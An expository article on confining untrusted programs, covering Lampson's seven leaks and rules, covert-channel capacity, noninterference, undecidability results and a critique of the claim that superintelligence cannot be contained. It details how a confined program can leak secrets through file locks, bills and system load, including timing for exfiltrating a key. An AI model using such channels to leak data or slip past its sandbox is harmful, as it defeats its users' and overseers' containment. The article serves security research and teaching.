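# Confining untrusted programs: when containment can be guaranteed and where the guarantees fail

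## The confinement problem and Lampson's rules

In computer security, confinement means running a program so that it can pass information only to its caller and can affect only what the caller gave it. People need it whenever they use software they have no good reason to trust, such as a tax calculator from an unknown vendor or an AI agent that runs commands on its user's computer. A sandbox is any mechanism that limits what a running program can read, change or contact. Sandboxes are common and most do some good, but whether one can guarantee confinement depends on what the program can do and how much of the machine it shares with other programs.

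Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). He imagined two programs on a shared computer, a customer that holds private data and a service that does a job for the customer but belongs to a different owner. The customer has to give the service some of its data; a service that computes income tax, for example, needs to know the income. Lampson saw that even if the computer blocked every unauthorised access, the service could still harm the customer by doing its job badly or by reporting the income to its owner.

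A customer who receives a wrong tax figure can take it to the vendor as evidence and claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened. Testing is a poor defence against leaks because a service that leaks can still return the right answer every time. Lampson knew of no general technical remedy for wrong answers short of certifying the program itself. He thought there was some hope of preventing leaks, and the confinement problem covers only that task. Confinement does not restrict the answer, which the caller is entitled to receive, so a perfectly confined program may still be wrong.

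Ordinary access control does not solve the problem. An access control system records who may read or change each file, and checks that record when a program makes a request. In the tax case the check correctly succeeds, because the customer wants the service to read the income, but it does not control what the service does with that information afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sorted the protection schemes of 1975 by what they could express, and gave this case its own class, "putting strings on information". Their example was a client who releases income information to a tax adviser and wants to keep the adviser from passing it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. The words "Top Secret" on a document place this kind of restriction on people, backed by severe penalties. They reported that few computer systems did the same, and that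 the mechanisms were incomplete. One example was ADEPT, a time-sharing system that labelled all output with the highest classification it had met among the inputs.

The gap remains. In *The Confinement Problem*, Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013) reviewed forty years of work, including SELinux, a set of mandatory access rules in Linux. An expert can write an SELinux policy that keeps a program with sensitive data away from the network card. But the policy cannot describe the indirect paths that make up the difficult part of Lampson's problem, so it leaves them open.

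Lampson wanted to confine arbitrary programs, so that no program could leak information once confined, whoever wrote it and for whatever purpose. He did not require every program to keep working under confinement, and a program that tries to escape may well halt.

### The parts of a shared machine

Customer and service both depend on a supervisor, the trusted software that runs the confined program and enforces the limits on it. In 1973 this was the operating system of a time-sharing computer. Today it may also be a programming language's runtime system or a hypervisor, which is explained below. The customer usually relies on more than the supervisor, since the hardware it runs on can also be faulty. The trusted computing base is everything, hardware and software, that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The US standards institute's glossary entry, NIST's *trusted computing base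 (TCB)*, includes all the mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. A small trusted computing base is better because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, mistakes that open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, since normal users do not try improper access. People have to find these mistakes by inspecting the design line by line, which they can do only if there is not too much of it.

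A process is a running program together with the memory it can address. *Virtual Memory, Processes, and Sharing in Multics* describes a time-sharing system in which each process runs in its own address space, independent of the others. A program therefore cannot refer to another's private memory unless the supervisor provides a way. A container is a group of processes to which the operating system gives a restricted view of the files, the network and the other processes. All the containers on a machine still share one operating system kernel, the core that controls the hardware.

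Virtual machines separate programs at a lower level. Software imitates a complete computer, and a whole operating system, called the guest, runs inside the imitation. A hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, creates the virtual machines and keeps them apart. According to *Towards a Periodic Table of Computer System Design Principles* (2025), a correct monitor intercepts each guest's privileged operations, which prevents one guest from compromising the others or the host. Making the monitor correct is hard, and Lampson's later *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out that the adversary has to find only one flaw. It ranks the options by their interfaces. An interface is the complete list of actions through which a confined program can affect anything outside itself. Physical separation is simpler than any software, and virtual machines are simpler than operating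 systems, because their interfaces are less complex and better specified.

If the supervisor is small enough, people can try to prove mathematically that it does its job. They can use a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Isabelle, to check every step of a formal proof. The proof shows that the program meets a specification, which formally states what the program must do or must never do. The proof does not cover any path that the specification leaves out.

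A covert channel is a path that was not meant to carry information but that a cooperating sender uses to leak it. A side channel is a path through which a program leaks information unintentionally. Crowell and colleagues give the example of timing attacks on cryptography, where an observer deduces something about the data from how long an operation takes. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) distinguishes the two by intent, since only the receiver is malicious in a side-channel attack. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) notes that the literature sometimes uses the terms interchangeably, and the two kinds of attack do use some of the same hardware. The difference matters for confinement because an honest programmer can rewrite a program to leak less, while a dishonest one wants the channel open and will look for the best way to use it. A supervisor that has to confine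 arbitrary programs therefore can't rely on the programmer's help.

Leaking information also differs from causing effects. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished the unauthorised release of information from its unauthorised modification and from the denial of its use to others. Lampson's note deals only with release. A program can delete its caller's files without leaking anything, or signal through the load on the processor without changing anything normally counted as an effect. Access control handles effects better than leaks because the supervisor can check each request to change something, and Lampson regarded that side of protection as solved well enough for his purposes. Any effect that an outsider can observe carries information, so a supervisor would also stop the leaks if it blocked every observable effect, but not if it blocked only the harmful ones.

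### Seven ways to leak

Lampson built up his account from examples, which he numbered from 0 to 6. They begin with the obvious.

In leak 0 the service has memory, so it can collect the customer's data and hand it over when its owner calls. In leak 1 it writes the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, where the owner can collect it later. A supervisor might respond by forbidding permanent files, but in leak 2 the service creates a temporary file and grants the owner access, and the owner must read it before it is deleted. Forbidding temporary files too would be unreasonable because many legitimate programs need them. In leak 3 the service sends a message to one of the owner's processes through the system's interprocess communication facility.

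Leak 4 is the bill, because the owner must get a copy and the service can encode data in it. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. For example, a bill in whole cents from $0.00 to $10.23 has 1,024 possible values, so it can carry ten bits on each call. Eliminating the leak takes more far-reaching measures. If the owner pays for the computing resources that the service consumes, the amount consumed can also carry data to the owner. Having the customer pay for them easily fixes this.

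Lampson credited leaks 5 and 6 to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, and leak 5 is the one worth studying. Many systems have an interlock that prevents one program from writing a file while another is reading it, so that the reader doesn't pick up a half-finished change. The interlock also lets a program find out whether somebody else has a file open by trying to open it. The service can use this leak without permission to write anything, as long as it can read a few files that its owner can write.

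The programs treat each file as a variable that is true when the file is open and false when it is closed. To set it to true, a program opens the file and keeps it open, retrying if the other program's test is briefly holding the file. To set it to false, the program closes the file. To test it, a program tries to open the file. Failure means the value is true; success means it is false, and the tester closes the file again at once. Lampson used three such files. One holds the data bit, and the other two, the send clock and the receive clock, keep the programs in step. With both clocks false at the start, one bit crosses as follows.

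1. The service sets the data file to the bit it wants to send, then sets the send clock to true.
2. The owner's program has been testing the send clock. When it finds the value true, it tests the data file, records the bit, and sets the receive clock to true.
3. The service finds the receive clock true and sets the send clock back to false.
4. The owner's program finds the send clock false and sets the receive clock back to false.
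5. The service finds the receive clock false. Both clocks are where they began, and the next bit can go.

Neither program can run ahead of the other, so the protocol works at whatever speeds the supervisor runs them. It needs no encoding against errors, and it doesn't alter the contents of any file. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* later presented the file interlock as a classic case, along with a similar one in which a process either fills up a disk or leaves room on it, and another process finds out which by requesting space.

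In leak 6, the service sends information by changing the system's performance, without using anything that belongs to its owner. It varies how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, or how often it makes the supervisor fetch memory from disk, and another program running at the same time detects the effect. Other users also affect performance, so the channel is noisy. Lampson said a suitable encoding would still get the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the service had any effect on performance, however small.

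### The rules

Before naming any rules, Lampson took for granted that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it must not preserve information within itself from one call to the next. This requirement prevents leak 0, and he considered it quite easy to enforce. In ALGOL, a programming language of the period, a procedure is memoryless if it uses no global variables and no "own" variables, which keep their values between calls. With other languages, a supervisor can get the same result by starting every call from a fresh copy of the program and discarding the copy afterwards.

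The first named rule is total isolation: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." Combined with memorylessness, it is sufficient for confinement, and it is the only one of the four rules for which Lampson claimed this without conditions. A program that calls nothing cannot open a file, send a message or take a lock. Programs in IMP, a textbook language with only variables, arithmetic, assignment, sequence, if and while, cannot express a call to another program.

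Lampson considered the rule quite impractical for realistic programs because he defined a call broadly, as any transfer of control that the confined program causes. Leak 5 shows that innocent-looking requests to the supervisor can carry data, so the program may make no requests to it at all. Leak 6 shows that refraining from requests is not enough. When a program touches a part of its memory that happens to be on disk, the supervisor has to fetch it, and when the program's turn on the processor runs out, the supervisor gives the next turn to another program. These are also calls, and no program on a shared machine can avoid them. Crowell and colleagues argue that under this rule a totally isolated process would have to be unobservable while it ran, so it could deliver no results and use no processor, storage or network.

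The transitivity rule lets a confined program do useful work by calling other programs, provided that each program it calls is also confined or is trusted by the customer. This prevents a service from leaking data through a helper. If every program in the chain of calls is confined, none of them can pass data outside. But the chain ends at the supervisor, which serves everybody and so cannot be confined. Transitivity is therefore sufficient only if the supervisor neither leaks the data nor helps a confined program leak it, and the customer has to take this on trust.

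To make a supervisor trustworthy, Lampson argued, its programmers must list every channel through which it could leak and block each one. He sorted his examples into three classes. Storage channels use something the supervisor maintains that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are ones the service is supposed to use. Covert channels, such as the load on the system, were never intended to carry information. (Most later writers use "covert" more broadly, to include the less obvious storage channels.) The file lock of leak 5 is a storage channel, and Lampson thought the techniques for closing such channels fairly straightforward. When somebody wants to write a file that a confined program is reading, the supervisor can give the confined program a copy to go on reading, and the writer proceeds without any indication that there was a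 reader. The main difficulty is recognizing that the lock is storage, since nobody would call it a storage device.

Lampson proposed masking for the other two classes, legitimate and covert channels. The caller must be able to determine everything that the confined program puts into them. For the bill, this means that the customer decides what the service may charge, which Lampson admitted seems absurd at first sight. He defended it by comparison with industrial purchasing, where a buyer sends a purchase order with a price on it and the vendor may decline the order. In practice the vendor would publish a formula from which the customer, or an intermediary whom both trust, works out the amount. A price that depends on the input still discloses something about the input, but the customer can read the formula beforehand and decide whether to accept the disclosure.

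Preventing leaks through the load on the system requires one more rule, called enforcement. A customer can specify that the service run for ten seconds and make two hundred disk references whatever the income figure is, but a dishonest service won't comply voluntarily. Enforcement requires the supervisor to make the program's input to covert channels match what the caller specified. The supervisor may have to slow the program down or generate unnecessary disk references. Masking and enforcement together block leaks 4 and 6. Lampson claimed that these rules were sufficient too, but only for channels that someone has already identified.

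Lampson called enforcement conceptually straightforward but conceded that the overhead might be high. In the example, if the specification allows ten seconds, a run that needs only one must wait out the other nine. The specified time must also be long enough for the slowest honest run, or the service will sometimes fail.

More seriously, Lampson also conceded that "there is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples covered the full range of possibilities he had been able to think of, and he treated them as a sufficient list for what he called a plausibility argument, which falls short of a proof. His rules cover what a supervisor must do about a channel once it is on the list, but not how to complete the list. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same obstacle in security generally. The objective is negative, that no unauthorised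 use occurs, so showing that a system meets it requires showing that somebody anticipated every possible threat.

Later researchers made the search more orderly. *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a lecture from Purdue University, describes Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, which has a row for each resource in the system and a column for each elementary operation. Each cell records whether the operation reads the resource, modifies it, or does both. If one party can modify an attribute and another can detect the change, the attribute is a possible storage channel. For a timing channel, the two parties also need a common reference for time. The method makes it harder to overlook a resource in the matrix, but the analyst must still judge whether the matrix contains every resource. Crowell and colleagues describe the result as better assurance without a guarantee.

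### How much a noisy channel carries

Where full enforcement would take too many resources, Lampson proposed limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead, for customers who can accept some leakage. To judge this option, customers need to know how much data a bad channel can carry, and intuition is a poor guide to that.

Suppose that the service signals through the system load, and that the owner's program misreads each bit with a probability of 40 per cent. Pure guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time, so the channel looks almost worthless. Information theory supplies the exact figure. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the capacity in bits per use is

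C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H(p) measures the uncertainty that the noise adds. At p = 0.4 the two terms are 0.529 and 0.442, which gives H = 0.971 and C = 0.029 bits per use. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that, at any rate below C, codes can make the chance of error as small as desired. If the service can use the channel 100 times a second, it can send up to 2.9 bits a second. Sending a 256-bit cryptographic key then takes about 8,800 uses, or 88 seconds.

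That figure is a limit, and reaching it takes good codes and long messages. But a crude method can still work. The service could send every bit 333 times and the receiver could take the majority, which would be wrong for about one bit in ten thousand. The whole key would then take about 85,000 uses, or around fourteen minutes, and have roughly a 97 per cent chance of arriving intact. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* likewise treats error-control coding as something the user of a noisy channel has to supply.

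Adding noise gives the defender only limited protection. If the error rate is ½ − ε, where ε is the receiver's advantage over guessing, the capacity is about 2.9 ε² for small ε. Leaking the key takes about two and a half hours at an error rate of 49 per cent, and about ten days at 49.9 per cent. The capacity is zero only when ε is zero, which agrees with Lampson's remark that any nonzero effect on performance is enough.

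In *Timing Channels*, Van Vleck (1990) recalls explaining the security of Multics to a colleague, Bob Mullen, in about 1976. He said that timing channels were unimportant because they were so slow, noisy and easily clogged. A few days later, Mullen showed him two processes running under average load on a large Multics installation at MIT. When someone typed a phrase into the first, the second typed it out a few seconds later, with an occasional X where the two had lost synchronization. Van Vleck had wrongly assumed that noise from other users would drown out the signal. The demonstration used only one machine, and neither man computed the bandwidth, but it is still good evidence for leak 6 because the channel worked with a primitive encoding and noise from the machine's ordinary users. Precise measurements of similar channels in processor caches came much later.

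Van Vleck concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel, because a process can observe whether it has to wait, and that may depend on what another process does. He also worked out what closing such channels, as Lampson's enforcement requires, would involve. To close the one Mullen had used, the supervisor would need extra bookkeeping and extra disk reads. To close the processor channel, it would have to allot turns in advance and leave the machine idle rather than give unused time to someone else. Van Vleck preferred to examine programs for hidden senders before letting them run on sensitive data. This is a reasonable policy for a site that can do it, but it gives up the aim of confining arbitrary programs.

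Bounding capacity became part of official practice. In November 1993, the US National Computer Security Center published a guide to covert channels, with Gligor (1993) as its primary author, that covers how to identify channels and estimate their bandwidth. But a bound on the rate protects a secret only in proportion to its size. A channel that carries one bit every hundred seconds would need about 25,000 years to move a gigabyte of records, but only a little over seven hours to deliver a 256-bit key. So a customer who relies on a bound also has to limit the running time and know how small the most valuable secret is.

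### Lipner's reply

Steven Lipner answered Lampson in November 1975 with *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, presented at the Symposium on Operating Systems Principles. He observed that confinement has the same goal as the mandatory controls that armed forces want for classified documents, which is to stop information from flowing to the wrong place. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had already developed a formal model of those controls. It gives every process a clearance and every object, such as a file, a classification. A process may not read an object classified above its clearance. A second rule, known as the \*-property, forbids it to write to an object classified below its clearance.

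In the tax case, one would classify the income figure above anything the owner may read and run the service at that higher level, so the owner could not read anything the service wrote. This prevents leaks 1, 2 and 3 without anyone having to examine what the service does. It also prevents leak 5 if the model treats the lock as an object and taking it as a write. Lipner thought that finding all the objects was difficult but possible. According to the Purdue lecture's summary, he concluded that one could close the storage and legitimate channels with little effect on efficiency.

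Lipner had suggested that the "high water mark" rule of the ADEPT system would work as well as the \*-property. Under that rule, a new object takes the classification of the most highly classified object its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, an informal working paper, replied that the rule can open a channel of its own. If other processes can detect that an object exists, whatever its classification, a confined program can send a ten-bit message by creating some number of objects below 1,024 and letting an outsider count them. The \*-property appears to forbid such detectable creation, and Saltzer proposed renaming it the confinement property. Lipner's claim that formal models can handle storage channels still stands, but the exchange shows that the choice of model matters and that even an expert writing on the subject could overlook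 a channel.

Lipner noted that timing channels depend on a process's ability to tell the time, which every process has in some form. To close these channels, the supervisor would have to give each process a virtual time that depends only on the process's own activities. A calculation would then seem to take the same time whether the machine was idle or busy, so a receiver inside the system could no longer observe the load. This remedy restricts the receiver, whereas Lampson had proposed restricting the sender by holding its load to a fixed pattern. Lipner was unsure that virtual time could work, because users have a sense of time outside the system, if only from a watch, and a person who notices that an answer came late has received information. Programs also have legitimate uses for the time, and Van Vleck later objected that false clock readings would restrict what programs can do and make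 them more complex.

Lipner was therefore much more pessimistic than Lampson about closing covert channels. He thought that doing so would be very difficult at least, and might well be impossible wherever programs share physical resources. It also seemed to impose a direct and unreasonable penalty on performance.

Later systems mostly bear out the split. Crowell and colleagues examined HiStar, a research operating system that labels files, threads and regions of virtual memory and controls the flow of information between them. They found that its design addressed storage channels well but left timing channels open, because its model does not include time at all. They also report that some researchers think a single channel can have aspects of both kinds, so the boundary is less clear than these findings suggest. Even where this formal approach succeeds, HiStar's labels are laborious for developers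 and users. In *Perspectives on security*, Lampson (2015) judged that no scheme for controlling information flow had so far been practical. He wrote of the remaining covert channels that "Abstractions don't keep secrets." For example, the supervisor presents a file as having contents and a name, but a program can also measure how long the disk takes to fetch it.

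## What theorems say about confining arbitrary programs

Lampson's rules close leaks one channel at a time, so they miss any channel that nobody has listed. Later theorists instead defined a leak as any case where changing the secret changes something an outsider can see, whatever path the information took. Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) introduced the absence of such leaks as a formal property called noninterference. The research institute SRI, whose computer science laboratory developed the theory, explains that one party to a system does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other sees afterwards.

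For a single program the definition is short. Divide the variables into secret and public ones, and write μ ≈ ν when the memories μ and ν hold the same values in all the public variables. Let c(μ) be the memory that the program c leaves behind when it starts from μ. The program satisfies noninterference if, for every pair of starting memories,

μ ≈ ν implies c(μ) ≈ c(ν).

If two runs of a program start with matching public values, their final public values also match, however much their secrets differ. Smith's tutorial, *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, limits this property to cases where both runs finish.

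In Lampson's tax example, the customer's income is secret, as is the tax figure, because only the customer receives it. The bill for the service is public. Noninterference requires that bill to be the same for every income, whereas Lampson's masking rule allowed some disclosure with the customer's consent. Noninterference removes the need to list the paths information can take inside the program, but someone still has to decide what an outsider can see. For example, a model that records only the final values of variables omits the load on the machine.

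### How an "if" leaks a secret without copying it

Suppose that the variable secret holds either 0 or 1, and that an outsider can read the variable leak when the following program ends.

```
leak := 0
if secret = 1 then leak := 1
```

After the program runs, leak equals secret, although no statement copies secret into leak. Two starting memories that differ only in secret produce different values of leak, so the program violates noninterference. Researchers call this an implicit flow, whereas "leak := secret" is an explicit flow. When secret is 0, the assignment on the second line never runs, and the outsider learns the secret because it did not run. A supervisor that only labelled data as the program copied it would miss this flow, because in that run leak holds a constant that was not copied from secret data.

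One can catch implicit flows by examining the program's text before it runs. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, arranged security classes in an order, and her model permits information to flow only upwards in it. In 1977 Dorothy and Peter Denning turned the model into a check that a compiler could perform, though they gave only intuitive arguments that the check was correct. In 1996 Volpano, Smith and Irvine, in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, restated it as a type system and supplied the proof. A type system is a set of rules for assigning a type to each part of a program, and a compiler rejects any program that the rules do not fit. Ordinary types separate numbers from text, for example. Here the types are security levels, and with two levels the rules come to this:

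- An expression is secret if it contains any secret variable, and public otherwise.
- A program may not assign a secret expression to a public variable.
- If the condition of an "if" or a "while" is secret, nothing inside it may assign to a public variable.

The last rule rejects the two-line program. It also rejects "if secret = 1 then leak := 5 else leak := 5", which is harmless because leak ends up as 5 either way. The second rule rejects "leak := secret − secret", which is harmless because it always stores zero. The check is quick because it depends only on which variables appear where, not on their values, but for the same reason it rejects safe programs like these two.

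The check rules out some programs, but Volpano and colleagues proved that every program that passes it satisfies noninterference. The proof compares two runs that start with the same public values and considers each kind of statement in turn. An assignment to a public variable uses only public variables on its right-hand side, so both runs store the same value. A loop with a secret condition may repeat a different number of times in each run, but its body can change only secret variables, so both runs leave the loop with their public variables unchanged.

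The theorem covers a small language without concurrency and does not automatically hold for larger ones. Smith gives a program with three threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side and share memory. Each thread passes the check, but together they copy the whole secret into a public variable, because one thread uses the secret to control the order in which the other two act. Later type systems restrict threads further to prevent this.

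Even in the small language, some leaks fall outside the definition. The loop "while secret ≠ 0 do skip", where "skip" does nothing, passes the check and runs forever unless the secret is zero. Anyone who can see whether it finished learns something about the secret. Running time can also leak information. Smith describes a program that does the same number of array updates whatever the secret is, but on a server with a 16-kilobyte data cache it took twice as long when the secret was 0, because two arrays kept displacing each other in the cache. In the fast case, the program used a single array that stayed in the cache. Most research on these type systems leaves such leaks aside. Smith defends this by arguing that people who run a program on their own computer may be able to stop outsiders from watching it. A sandbox would have to provide that protection.

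### Why no test can sort every program

A type system may reject harmless programs. Even a cleverer check cannot accept every program that satisfies noninterference and reject every program that does not. This follows from a result in computability theory that Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Turing showed that no algorithm decides whether an arbitrary program will eventually halt. Suppose there were such an algorithm, H. Somebody could then write a program D that takes a program's text as input and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H answers yes and halts if H answers no. When given its own text, D therefore halts exactly when H answers that it does not. H is wrong about D, so no such H exists.

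The result transfers to leaks in one step. Take any program T that does not touch the variables secret and leak, and add a line at the end:

```
T
leak := secret
```

If T halts, the program runs the second line and leaks. If T runs forever, the program never reaches that line, so it doesn't leak. An exact test for leaks would therefore decide whether T halts, which no algorithm can do for every T. The argument works even for IMP, if its variables can hold integers of any size. In 1953 Henry Rice proved the more general result that no algorithm can decide a property of what programs compute unless every program has the property or none does.

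### The claim that superintelligence cannot be contained

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the same reduction to harm. They imagined a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, held in perfect containment while experts test it to decide whether to release it. The machine runs a program R on an input D, which represents the state of the world. An ideal supervisor would use a function Harm(R, D) that returns true if running R on D would harm people and false otherwise, and would allow the run only if it returned false.

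"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" proves that no function Harm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm people. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls HarmHumans, an operation that harms people and takes a finite time. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem. The paper then assumes that a superintelligent program can simulate any other program and can call HarmHumans, and concludes that the containment problem is incomputable.

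The proof is correct, but it supports a much weaker claim than the title. Alfonseca and colleagues counted a machine as containable only if the supervisor blocks every harmful run and allows every other one. The impossibility comes from the second requirement, since a supervisor that refuses everything meets the first without predicting anything. A useful supervisor lies somewhere between refusing everything and meeting both requirements, and it may refuse some harmless programs, as the type system above does. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice one has to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Those errors need not include missed harm, because a supervisor can make all of them by refusing harmless programs.

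A supervisor can also limit a program without predicting what it will do. HaltHarm is dangerous only because it can call HarmHumans. If the interface doesn't offer that operation, HaltHarm can run indefinitely without causing that harm. The proof itself relies on isolation, because it assumes that HaltHarm harms nobody while running T on the grounds that a Turing machine (the abstract computer that represents T) is isolated from the outside world. The theorem therefore assumes that isolation works, and shows that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it would be safe without isolation.

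Limiting the number of steps has a similar effect. Whether a program does harm within its first million steps on a given input is decidable, because the supervisor can run it for that many steps in isolation and observe what it does. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, classify such a trial run as a legitimate check in advance, as long as it is certain to end with a yes or a no. A supervisor that refuses any program still running at the step limit will refuse HaltHarm whenever T is slow, whether or not T would eventually halt. It will also refuse harmless programs that are slow. A trial run tests only the inputs the supervisor tried, so if a program will later receive new inputs, it is safer to apply the step limit to the real run and stop the program when it reaches the limit.

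Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledged that formal verification succeeds for restricted classes of programs, such as train scheduling, but argued that it cannot help with a superintelligence, because people would want to give it powerful sensors and set it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change. This argument is about usefulness and may well be right for some tasks, but it does not follow from the theorem. One can restrict what a program may do to the world without restricting its internal computation. It is still difficult to specify which actions are harmful, especially when the action is advice that a person may follow. The proof does not address this difficulty, because it assumes that the control strategies can be stated precisely in a programming language.

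The paper also compares containment with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the Turing machine of a given small size that writes the most symbols before halting. When the paper was written, about forty machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case by proving that every such machine that halts on a blank tape does so within 47,176,870 steps, and a proof assistant checked the proof. A problem that is undecidable in general can therefore have a provable answer in a particular case. But the effort needed grows without limit as the machines get larger, and the paper reasonably treats this as a warning against plans to inspect a huge, unfamiliar program and certify it as harmless.

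### Restricting the rules until the question has an answer

Operating system researchers had met undecidability much earlier, in a question that looks far simpler than whether a program is harmful. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied how access rights spread. They described a system by a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Each command changes the table through a fixed sequence of basic operations, which enter or delete a right or create or destroy a subject or object. A command may first check that certain rights are present. In one example, Sam creates a file called Data, which makes him its owner, and a second command lets him give Joe the right to read it.

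Before giving a right away, an owner would like to know whether it could end up with somebody else. This depends on whether any sequence of commands can put the right into a cell that lacked it. That question is undecidable in general, even though the commands contain no loops and do no arithmetic.

The proof builds a Turing machine out of access rights. A Turing machine has a long tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that moves along the tape, rewriting symbols according to the machine's current state. Harrison and colleagues represented each cell by a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that its subject has over itself. The subject at the head's position also has a right over itself that represents the machine's state. Each move becomes a command that deletes some rights and enters others, and when the head reaches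 new tape, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary machine will. Harrison and colleagues added that the question is undecidable even for a single, suitably chosen set of commands.

The same paper shows that the question becomes decidable if every command performs only one basic operation. Such a command cannot create a subject and give it rights in the same step, so the system can no longer build a tape of linked cells. If a leak is possible, it can then happen within a bounded number of steps, so an algorithm can check every sequence of commands up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that the original proof wrongly ignored commands that delete rights.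 Deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak under the original paper's definition. They supplied a corrected proof of the same result.

One operation per command is too few for a practical system. Even creating a file in the paper's model of UNIX takes two, one to create the file and one to record its owner. Harrison and colleagues called the restricted class "not terribly realistic". They also considered systems that cannot create anything new, which in a sense include real computers, since those have finite memory. The question is decidable for these systems, but it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and the known methods for problems this hard can take exponential time.

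A better restriction appeared in the same year. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system, known as the take-grant model, in which security is decidable in time proportional to the system's size. In this model, subjects and objects are points, and rights are labelled arrows between them. A subject with the "take" right over another may acquire any right the other has, and a subject with the "grant" right may pass on any right of its own. Subjects may also create new points and give up rights.

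The take-grant model allows unrestricted creation, but its rules are fixed, so nobody can write commands that simulate a Turing machine. When every point in the graph is a subject, a subject can obtain the right to read a file exactly when some subject already has that right and a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in either direction, connects the two. An algorithm can check this by following each arrow once. The check assumes that every subject along the chain cooperates, so it may report access that would not occur otherwise, but confinement requires this caution.

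A designer who wants guarantees can therefore choose rules that make the question easy to answer, instead of choosing general rules and hoping to analyse the result. Harrison and colleagues similarly wrote that their theorem should not discourage people who verify operating systems, since it only obliges them to consider restricted or individual cases. Even then, information can leak despite the controls on rights, as Lampson's file-lock example showed.

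### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

Most deployed sandboxes monitor a program as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule, rather than analysing it beforehand. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised what such monitors can achieve. Its definition of a monitor covers firewalls and most operating system and hardware mechanisms, but excludes compilers and theorem provers, which can reason about runs that have not happened.

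A monitor of this kind has access only to the steps taken so far. It can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy requires every run to be acceptable and each run's acceptability depends on that run alone. The monitor must also reject an unacceptable beginning even if later steps could put it right, because the program might stop before taking them. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some identifiable bad thing never happens.

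Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Once the program has read a file, the monitor stops it if it tries to send a message. Access control is also a safety property, because a violation can be identified as soon as it happens. A promise that a customer who pays will eventually receive the service is not a safety property, because at every moment the service might still arrive.

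Noninterference fails the first condition because it compares runs with one another. Two harmless programs, A and B, can begin like the leaky two-line program from earlier, by setting leak to 0 and testing whether secret is 1. Whatever the result, A then does nothing more and B sets leak to 1. The leaky program takes the same steps as A when secret is 0 and the same steps as B when secret is 1. A monitor that lets A and B finish must therefore let the leaky program finish too, because each run of the leaky program could have come from A or B, and the leak appears only when its two runs are compared.

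Stopping the program partway through does not solve the problem either. A monitor that stopped it just before "leak := 1" would do so only when secret is 1, so anyone who noticed the interruption would learn the secret.

Removing some of the runs that a design permits never breaks a safety property, but it can break noninterference. For example, a design might allow a program to output either 0 or 1 at random. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit produces only permitted outputs, yet it leaks the secret. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes that stepwise development, in which engineers gradually refine a design into a program, works well for safety properties but tends not to preserve security properties.

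Monitors can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as the ban on sending after reading. This ban stops a program from sending out the contents of a file, but it also stops a program that reads its settings from a file and then sends an unrelated message. Its strength depends on how "send" is defined. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send messages, some of them obscure, and that the definition has to include them all. The channels Lampson listed would therefore have to be included.

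Later work narrowed the class of enforceable policies. Hamlen and colleagues showed that Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since no actual monitor can enforce some of the policies that meet them. Schneider had already identified time as a difficulty. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody waits more than a thousand execution steps for a resource, because it can halt the program before the next step, but it cannot enforce the same rule in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program halts. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, added this to the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

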